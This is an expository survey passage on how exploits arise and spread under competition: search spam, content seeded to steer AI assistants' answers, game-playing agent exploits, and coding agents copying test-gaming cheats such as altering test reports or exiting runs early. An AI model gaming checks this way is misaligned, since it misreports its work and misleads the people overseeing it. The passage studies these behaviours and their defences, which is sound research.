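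Content farms exploited the text of pages instead of links. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011) describes them as sites, such as eHow, that generated articles based on popular searches. Google announced a response on 24 February 2011 in *Finding more high-quality sites in search*. The change, later known as Panda, lowered the rank of sites that copied content or weren't very useful, and noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries.

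A browser extension that let users block sites gave Google a separate measure of what people wanted. Google had not used this data to design Panda, yet the change addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all English-language users and began using data on blocked sites in the ranking itself. This gave the ranking better information, but the blocking data was no longer a fully independent check. In August, Google extended Panda to other languages, where it typically affected 6% to 9% of queries, according to *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

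The next major change, Penguin, came on 24 April 2012. In *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Google said it would lower the rank of sites that used tricks such as keyword stuffing and link schemes. The change noticeably affected about 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, one of the more heavily spammed languages. Google kept the signals it used secret so publishers could not work around them. Keyword stuffing was older than PageRank, so earlier fixes had evidently not ended it. Paid links also survived Penguin, and Google warned against them again ten months later in *A reminder about selling links that pass PageRank* (2013).

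On 5 March 2024, in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google announced policies against three further practices. The broadest policy bans mass-producing pages to rank in search, whether people or software write them. Google had previously banned such pages when software generated them, but it had become hard to tell how a page was made. The other two policies cover the reuse of expired domains, such as putting casino pages on a former medical site, and third-party content that exploits a trusted site's reputation.

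Google reported in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that, by 26 April, its results had 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, compared with the 40% reduction it had expected. The figure includes the effect of earlier work that began in 2022, and Google did not publish the evaluation behind it. The percentages for Panda and Penguin measure the share of queries whose results changed, so they can't show which repair helped people most.

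These announcements show that a few broad kinds of exploit remained in use for many years. They cover only exploits that Google noticed and chose to discuss, so they can't show what share of all exploits publishers found.

### Why competitors copy

A simple model shows why thousands of publishers may use only a few exploits. Suppose the n publishers using an exploit split its total value V equally, and a publisher who searches for a new exploit of the same value finds one with probability q. If copying and searching cost the same, copying earns more on average as long as V/n is greater than qV, or n is less than 1/q. If q is one in a thousand, about 1,000 publishers can share each exploit before searching becomes more profitable, so ten equally valuable exploits could support about 10,000 publishers.

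If the operator closes an exploit, it becomes worthless to all its users at once, and it is worth searching for new ones again. Patches in SocioHack similarly forced a single AI model to move on to other exploits. This model of competition leaves out differences in cost and skill, as well as how quickly copying spreads. That speed depends on the propagation factor, which is the growth in an exploit's share from one round of copying to the next.

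*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) studied copying in a controlled competition. Fifty-two students wrote texts of up to 150 words for 31 search queries, such as "used car parts", over eight rounds. Five or six students competed on each query, and a high rank earned them extra course credit. The students did not know the ranking function, which combined 25 features of the text, but after each round they saw the ranking and one another's texts.

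Texts that lost for at least four rounds and then won had gradually become more like earlier winners. For example, a text's share of the query's words rose if it had fewer of them than the winner and fell if it had more. Students could copy passages but not whole texts, because the organizers ranked duplicates last.

Imitating the winner makes sense even without knowing the ranking function. Suppose the score rises with some feature up to a single peak and then falls. If a text with a value of 0.3 on that feature loses to one with 0.6, the peak lies above 0.3. Any value between 0.3 and 0.6 then scores better than 0.3, and any value below 0.3 scores worse. The loser can therefore raise its score by moving towards the winner, but moving past the winner may lower it. Raifer and colleagues proved that losers move towards the last winner in one equilibrium of a repeated game with such a ranking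 function. The function they actually used did not have a single peak on every feature, but the students' changes still fitted the prediction.

The researchers also tried to predict which text would win when the previous winner lost its place. A classifier that used only changes in the texts and their similarity to the last winner correctly labelled 87.8% of texts as winners or losers. Labelling every text a loser would have been correct for 75.3%. This is good evidence that imitation helped students win, but weaker evidence of how many students imitated, because the data on gradual changes come only from texts that eventually won.

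Annotators judged fewer texts relevant to their query as the competition went on. Part of this decline came from the design, because from the second round the ranking also favoured texts that differed from a relevant example given to all the students. However, keyword stuffing became more common after the fifth round, when the organizers had increased the reward for a high rank. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that ranking pages by their probability of being relevant, the standard principle in search, can be suboptimal once authors respond to the ranking.

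Mordo and colleagues replaced the students with language models of fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some models received only prompts describing the rankings from the last two or three rounds, while others had also trained on pairs of top-ranked and bottom-ranked texts for 450 queries. The trained models consistently ranked higher than the prompted ones, including under ranking functions they had not trained on. A single optimizer with enough feedback can therefore beat competitors that learn only from recent winners. This result covers only rank, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from exploits and how much from better texts.

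### A year of product searches

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, measured how well real search engines resist spam. They searched Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which returns Google's results) for "best" followed by each of 7,392 product categories, such as headphones, and collected the top 20 results. They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study in effect compares Google's ranking with Bing's.

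For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages and ranks results with a simple word-based method. They counted pages with affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission when a reader clicks or buys. They also sorted the sites that appeared most often into categories such as shops, magazines and spam.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classified as reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
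|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| Whole page collection | 2.35% | 7% | not measured |

Affiliate links give publishers a reason to pursue rank, but they are not exploits in themselves, since an honest review can carry one. Reviews with affiliate links had the least varied vocabulary of any group of pages. Pages nearer the top of the results also had steadily more affiliate links on average, although the number of links on an individual page could not be used to predict its rank.

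The comparison with the whole collection exaggerates the problem, because few pages in the collection are reviews. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison, but it also found fewer reviews. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest several reasons for ChatNoir's lower share of affiliate pages, including that publishers optimize for Google and Bing. If that is one of the reasons, some of the exploits work only on the rankings they were built for.

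Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared soon afterwards, and large sites that mass-produced superficial reviews often disappeared for a while and then returned. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell after several updates and slowly rose again between them. On Bing, this number fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, and the researchers could not determine why.

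Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, but the vocabulary of pages became less varied on all three commercial search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the search engines' updates help, but mostly for a short time.

They also saw spam on domains that publishers had probably bought or hijacked, and found that magazines with low-quality review sections were the most common newcomers among the top sites. Both resemble practices that Google's policies addressed in March 2024, so publishers were already using these tricks widely before specific rules against them appeared.

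### Competition to appear in AI answers

AI assistants that search the web have given publishers a new target to optimize for. These assistants retrieve pages and write one answer from them, so publishers try to get their pages cited or their products named in that answer, a practice called generative engine optimization. Anyone can post to some of the sources the assistants use. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a study in which about 30% of the citations in answers to political questions led to user-generated content. That study measured exposure to such content and did not test whether anyone was manipulating the answers.

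In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a commercial operation in China that publishes promotional articles for paying clients. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, then used client names and posting patterns to find other accounts in the same network. On three content platforms, they analysed 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. In a check on one platform, 92% of the accounts that their method assigned to the network belonged to it.

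The accounts had almost no human audience. On the video platform Bilibili, the median account had nine followers. The articles were also repetitive. The researchers found 478 title templates the network had used at least ten times, and 97% of these appeared on several accounts. The most common, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. Rankings and other recommendation articles made up 16% of the promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57% in 2025.

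The 1,985 accounts share clients and templates and often publish the same article within an hour of one another, so they do not count as 1,985 independent optimizers. Like the copies in an evolution strategy, they make one search look like a large population.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for product recommendations in categories that the network promotes. Of the 1,580 different pages that the assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% came from known accounts in the network. Including likely copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%. Counting every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage.

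In a second test with eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category. The articles may have helped little-known clients come this close to the leading brands, but the comparison can't establish that. Clients that had published more articles were not named more often, and some clients also had independent coverage. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% of the time otherwise, but this is also only an association.

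One case links the network's articles more directly to an AI assistant's answers. The network had published 1,185 articles about a bicycle brand through 188 accounts. Many of the articles used a made-up hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank bicycle brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. Of the 98 references behind the answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

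In March 2026, a national television programme in China showed that a similar service had made major assistants recommend a fictitious product within days. The programme featured ranked lists, which the network then used less. On the main Bilibili accounts, titles with rankings fell from 50% of promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing such articles each month did not fall.

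The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the first days of September, when 71 of its 80 new articles took other forms. Some warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then presented the client's "real" position. The change coincided with a bulletin from China's internet regulator against this kind of marketing, but Tang and colleagues could not establish that the bulletin caused it. Most of the accounts that published the new articles had published rankings for the same client in August.

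## Exploits in populations of agents trained against each other

When agents train against each other, each agent's score depends on what the others do. Because the others are also learning, a behaviour that once earned a high score may later earn a low one, just as a web page can lose its rank without changing when a competitor's page overtakes it.

In the equations for a single policy-gradient run, an exploit had a fixed advantage D over honest behaviour. Suppose instead that an exploit gains 1 point unless the opponent uses a countermeasure, and costs 0.2 points in lost time either way. If the opponent uses the countermeasure in a share q of games, the advantage is

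D = (1 − q) − 0.2 = 0.8 − q.

The exploit spreads while q is below 80% and declines when q is above 80%. A learning opponent can therefore force an optimizer to search again, as the patches in SocioHack do, and the new search may reach parts of the environment that neither side has used before.

### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The playing area contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place. The hiders scored 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents received no points for using objects.

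| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
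| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes they don't need before building |

The researchers called riding the box "box surfing". It relied on a flaw in the simulator that let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held it carried the box with it. Baker and colleagues had expected agents to stop developing new strategies after they learned to lock the ramps. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted the chasing and the shelters but not box surfing.

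Competition led seekers to box surfing by removing easier options. While the ramps were free, seekers could use them to enter a shelter, so box surfing gave them little extra advantage. Once the hiders had locked the ramps away, a seeker that surfed even occasionally had a clear advantage. Seekers still needed about 270 million more games to discover it, over twice as many as all the earlier stages combined.

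The hiders then partly closed the exploit by locking the boxes, but teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. An opponent can repair a flaw like this only if it has a countermove. Packt Hub lists another exploit in which hiders, in rare cases, took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The designers responded with a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the playing area. In other exploits on the list, hiders used the physics of the ramps to remove them from the playing area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a ramp from the right angle.

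Up to six agents played at once, but in the reported experiments they all shared one set of weights, so there was only one optimizer. Agents with separate weights also went through all six stages but needed more games. The opposition between the two teams' scores therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of optimizers. Baker and colleagues did not train seekers against hiders that had stopped learning, which would have shown how many of the physics exploits depended on competition.

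### The AlphaStar league

Hide-and-seek used self-play, in which an agent trains against itself. Self-play can leave weaknesses undetected, because in a symmetric game an agent breaks even on average against an exact copy, however badly it plays. For example, an agent that plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30% wins as often as it loses against its copy. But an opponent that always plays paper beats it in 40% of games and loses in 30%, a gain of 0.1 points per game. An agent's exploitability is the most that any opponent can gain against it above the fair result.

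Self-play would push an agent that favours rock in rock-paper-scissors towards paper, which makes it vulnerable to scissors, and then towards scissors, which makes it vulnerable to rock. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes agents in this cycle forgetting how to beat strategies they once defeated. The usual remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions of the agent, but DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies from many kinds of unit.

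Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore trained a league of twelve agents with different jobs:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, learned to beat everyone. They trained against themselves and against past members of the league.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
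- Six league exploiters trained against all past members, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The researchers regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve agents as new opponents, and the league had almost 900 by the end. After a main exploiter joined the league, they reset it to a policy that imitated human players so that it would look for a new exploit. They sometimes reset league exploiters too.

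An exploiter can find a strategy that beats the main agent and loses to most others. An agent that has to beat everyone would abandon such a strategy, since its average result is poor. The main agent also has little reason to defend against it if it trains on all opponents equally, because losing every game to one opponent in 900 lowers its average win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The league therefore chose opponents for its main agents largely by difficulty, with a weight of

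(1 − x)^p,

where x is the main agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Suppose p is 2, and the main agent wins 95% of its games against 899 opponents and 10% against one exploiter. The exploiter then gets about 26% of these games. With equal weights it would get 0.1%.

In a smaller experiment with one race and one map, the main agents reached a rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. On the usual Elo scale, a 284-point lead means winning about 84% of games. Some of the gain may come from the extra games that exploiters play. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players, but Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches didn't measure how well people could exploit the agents in repeated play.

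A league with exploiters can still lack variety. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller version of the league, with one main agent and four exploiters, whose strategies were far less diverse than its builders wanted. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters found weaknesses much better when each trained towards a particular goal. Both results suggest that a group of searchers searches more widely when its members are pushed in different directions.

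### Adversarial policies against Go programs

KataGo is an open-source program that learned the board game Go by self-play and plays at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained networks solely to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to find out how KataGo would reply to a move, but had no access to the network's weights.

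The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, then ended the game by passing too. KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stones. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

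They then repeated the attack on the repaired program and got a different exploit. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo rated as safe until just before the adversary captured it. This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary is otherwise weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it.

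KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions, which stopped the original adversary almost completely. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the network design caused the weakness.

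| Go program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
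| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are not directly comparable, because more search makes a program harder to beat. For example, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions. The defences made new attacks take more resources to develop, but each protected well only against attacks it had already been exposed to.

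Nine rounds of attack and defence produced only variations on the cyclic attack, perhaps because each attacker continued training from the previous one. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, came from an attacker that started from an earlier stage of training. A different starting point can lead to a different exploit, though the separately trained attacker in the table began at the same early stage and found another cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a program has little reason to explore when its opponent chooses moves in the same way.

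*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another approach, MADRID, which searches directly for varied situations in which a trained agent plays badly. It uses quality-diversity search and does not train an adversary.

### Exploits of an opponent and exploits of the score

The cyclic attack wins under the ordinary rules of Go by exploiting an opponent's mistake, whereas an exploit of the score relies on a flaw in how results are measured. The early-passing trick depends on both a mistake and a flaw, since KataGo has to pass at the wrong time and the rules have to count stones that human players would normally agree to remove.

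Whether a behaviour is a reward exploit also depends on the true objective. The cyclic adversary does what its designers want if they only want to beat KataGo, but it exploits the score if they want a strong Go player and use the win rate against KataGo to measure strength. Changing the opponent is a simple test, which the cyclic adversary fails because it loses to amateurs.

An exploit that works against one opponent may be useless against another. Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on an early version of KataGo did not transfer well to later versions. The exploits a search could find therefore change as the opponents learn, which makes coverage harder to define than it is for a fixed score.

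Separately built opponents can share a weakness. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People have since used the attack against several other programs.

### Population-based training

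Agents can also compete for a place in the population without playing one another. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), many networks train at the same time with different settings, such as learning rates. At intervals, a low-scoring network replaces its weights and settings with those of a better one, changes the settings slightly, and continues training. The paper calls the copying step "exploit", a use of the word unrelated to reward exploits.

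Copying helps because no network spends its whole training run on bad settings, but it also spreads any exploit that the better network has learned. Suppose there are 20 networks, and in each round the four with the lowest scores each copy a random one of the top four. If one network has an exploit that scores higher than any network can without exploits, and continued training doesn't remove it, all 20 will have it after six or seven rounds on average. Selection spreads exploits through an evolutionary search in the same way, but here the copies start with exactly the same weights.

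The population loses diversity even without an exploit. If the rankings in this example were pure luck, the chance that two networks descended from different starting networks would halve about every 24 rounds, falling to about 5% after 100 rounds. The population would still contain 20 networks, but they would be closely related and have similar weaknesses. The AlphaStar league did nearly the opposite when it reset its exploiters and had them search again.

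Copying can also favour settings that improve performance early but lead to a worse final result. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for a long time before lowering it. Population-based training greedily favours short-term improvement, so it can end with worse networks than such a schedule.

### Failures that need several optimizers

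*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes five types of failure that arise between systems, even when their designers never meant them to conflict.

In accidental steering, several systems together change their environment in a way that at least one of them did not predict. For example, several navigation apps might send drivers down the same quiet street and jam it. Each app's advice would have been good if the others had not given it too.

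In adversarial misalignment, an opponent picks situations that its victim misjudges, as the cyclic adversary does with KataGo. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent feeds a system false or selected evidence, as when promotional articles led Baidu's assistant to repeat an invented ranking of bicycle brands. In goal co-option, the opponent changes something the victim runs on or relies on. For example, an agent could edit a shared test file so that a rival's training rewarded wrong answers.

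The remaining type, coordination failure, occurs when agents with compatible goals still clash. For example, sellers might all prefer a market with honest product descriptions, but each could gain customers by exaggerating.

### Language models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested whether training for success in such markets makes language models less honest. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

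GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Win rate | Type of false content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
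| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. The audience saw only the pitches, so it could not tell that this detail was made up. Such a claim is an exploit because it can win votes without being accurate. Populist language also became more common in the election messages. El and Zou count it as misalignment, but it is less clearly an exploit because a campaign might want it.

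The study's abstract gives relative increases, which make the changes sound larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deception from the other. That rise is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%. It may be noise, because GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate.

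The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, education and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism again increased on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gain in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But real shoppers can check claims elsewhere, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might discourage making things up.

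Each model in the experiment competed against its own second draft, and no rival adapted to it, so there was less competition than the title suggests. The training is closer to picking the better of two samples, as in best-of-n, and then teaching the model to imitate it. A single company that optimized its advertising against a fixed audience could get the same result. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would have to train several sellers against one another and compare them with a seller trained alone on the same number of audience votes.

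## How an exploit passes from one agent to another

An exploit one agent learns may spread to others. If the agents all run the same model, a training update adds the exploit to their shared weights, so every copy has it at once. Agents with separate weights have to see the exploit in something another agent wrote, understand it and copy it, as Kaggle contestants do with public notebooks. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of spread as an epidemic that needs a usable communication path and a recipient that adopts the behaviour.

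### Shared weights and training data

Sharing weights can suppress an exploit as well as spread it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training lowered this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average.

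The difference arises because an update on one problem also changes the model's answers to the others. Training on a problem where the checker accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all problems, and training on one where the checker rejects it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own weights, the number of problems whose checker accepted the same wrong answer had little effect. The result also depended on step size. The 16% is an average of ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, but with steps three times as large, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs.

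Training data can carry an exploit between models that don't share weights. Khalifa and colleagues found that models learned to cheat after fine-tuning on another model's solutions. They also varied the share of cheats among 2,000 of these solutions. When 5% were cheats, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate in later reinforcement learning levelled off at about 19%. When 10% or 20% were cheats, it reached roughly half. Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% at all three shares, but sooner at the higher ones.

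An exploit can pass to another model through training data that does not show it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a model so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess program, then had it write 100,000 sequences of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences alone. The copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original. Sequences from models without the cheating tendency did not raise the rate.

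This transfer seems to require closely related models. Both models in the chess experiment started from the same weights, and earlier research on a simpler trait, a preference for owls, found no transfer between different base models. A group of models built from different base models may therefore be less exposed to it.

### Copying from code, plans and shared memory

Hu and colleagues tested whether agents copy exploits from one another's work without further training. They first trained four base models the same way, using synthetic documents about three exploits, ordinary instruction training and 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B came to favour using a configuration file to change the test report. The other three favoured ending the test run early, though Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started later and did so less often.

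These differences depended on how the models had learned about the exploits. When the prompt used during reinforcement learning described all three exploits, all four models mainly used the same one, ending the test run early. A group of different models may therefore lose much of its diversity if they all read the same description.

The researchers then used the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B as sources and 14 other agents, none trained to exploit the tests, as targets. In the simplest experiment, a target read a few of a source's submissions to other problems, with a note that each had passed the automated grader, and then solved a new problem. In another experiment, the source wrote a plan in words and the target turned it into code. In a third, the source and the target worked through 12 problems and recorded their submissions and results in a shared memory.

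The table shows how often nine of the targets produced a confirmed exploit. The code columns cover five submissions from the source, and the plan column covers a single attempt.

| Target | Code with configuration file | Code with early exit | Plans from the Qwen source | Memory shared with the Qwen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
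| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 14.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.7% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |

The other five targets copied from code at most 1% of the time. No target produced an exploit on the first attempt when given plans from an ordinary planner.

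Targets copied the configuration file more readily than the early exit. Hu and colleagues suggest that the file looks like reusable test equipment, while a bare exit command seems unrelated to the problem. Llama-3.3-70B copied no exploits on its first attempt after reading five code submissions, but it used an exploit on 16% of tasks when it worked from plans. It could evidently write an exploit once the instructions spelled it out, so its low rate with code does not show that it was unwilling to cheat.

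Some targets copied exploits only after their own code had failed. When the researchers let targets revise their code up to eight times after failed tests, GPT-5.5 used an exploit in 14.5% of the initially failed cases with three submissions from the Qwen source, and in 24.9% with ten. It would have appeared nearly immune if only first attempts had been counted.

### The propagation factor

To test whether exploits would persist without their source, the researchers built chains in which each agent read passing submissions from the agent before it, so only the first agent saw the source's work. Their theory of these chains depends on a single number, the propagation factor.

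Let x be the share of exploits among the submissions that one agent hands to the next, and let k be the number of submissions the next agent reads before each attempt. Let θ be its chance of using the exploit if exactly one of the k contains it, and u its chance of passing without an exploit if none does. When x is small, the agent sees an exploit with probability of about kx and uses it with probability of about kxθ. It passes without an exploit with probability of about u. Agents hand on only passing submissions, so exploits make up about kxθ/u of the next set. Each round therefore multiplies the share by

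R = kθ/u.

Suppose an agent reads five submissions (k = 5), copies a lone exploit 10% of the time (θ = 0.1) and passes the task honestly 40% of the time (u = 0.4). Then R is 1.25, and a 1% share of exploits grows to about 3% in five rounds. If the tasks are easier and u is 0.8, R is about 0.63 and the share shrinks by more than a third each round. Hard tasks favour exploits because agents pass on fewer honest solutions, even if they are no more willing to cheat. Difficulty may also raise θ if agents cheat when they can't find a solution.

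Across all 163 test problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits, but exploits persisted in several chains on problems that a target could solve honestly in at most half of its attempts. Exploits grew most clearly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the early exit. On hard tasks, this model's estimated R was 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the exploit came with comments that justified it, and below 1 when it did not.

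Those comments became more common and more persuasive along the chains, which made the exploit much easier to pass on. Qwen3-235B copied it 66.9% of the time from the sixth agent's code, but 12.1% of the time from the original Gemma source. One possible reason is selection, since agents copy persuasive versions more often, which gives later agents more copies to read and elaborate. Testing each target only against the original source would not have shown this change.

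Hu and colleagues also tested the dilution directly. In the Gemini chains on hard tasks, they replaced a share h of the candidate submissions with known honest solutions. The factor then becomes

R = (1 − h)kθ / [(1 − h)u + h].

The estimates of θ and u implied that exploits would stop growing when h reached about 53%. Exploits grew at h = 0, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. In the worked example, where R is only 1.25, replacing about 9% of the submissions would be enough to stop the growth.

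Diversity among the agents can also slow the spread. Suppose half of the agents in the example never copy the exploit but pass honestly as often as the others, and everyone reads randomly chosen submissions. The average θ is then 0.05, and R falls from 1.25 to 0.63. A group with several kinds of model may find more exploits than a uniform group but spread each one less easily.

An exploit with a factor above 1 can still disappear by chance while it is rare. In the example, a 1% share gives each attempt about a 0.5% chance of producing the exploit. If agents make 100 attempts in the next round, there is a 61% chance that none of them produces it. With 1,000 attempts, this chance is under 1%. Large groups are therefore more likely both to discover a rare exploit and to retain it.

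An epidemic is also possible when R is below 1, because R describes spread only while a small share of submissions contains the exploit. Suppose agents ignore an exploit that appears in only one of the five submissions but always copy one that appears in all five. R is then zero, yet if every submission already contains the exploit, every later one will too. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* adds that limits on capacity, repeated contacts and common causes of failure can shift the threshold for spread, so the threshold has to be estimated for each deployment.

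A reviewer can lower R by keeping exploits out of what agents share. If it lets through a fraction *a* of exploits and a fraction *b* of honest solutions that pass the tests, it multiplies R by *a*/*b*. In the example, a reviewer would stop the growth if it let exploits through less than 80% as often as honest solutions. For an R of 3.40, the limit is 29%. Hu and colleagues tested reviewers that blocked most exploits, but most of these reviewers let more through when told that the code had passed the tests. The strictest ones also rejected some honest solutions.

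### Accepted and rejected cheats

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using ordinary released models. No source agent had been trained to cheat. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are faulty in ways that no correct program can pass. Every agent was told not to cheat and could report the problem instead.

Cheating rose from 7% among agents working alone to 94% among those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. This difference overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents given that instruction cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 17% to 58%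 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

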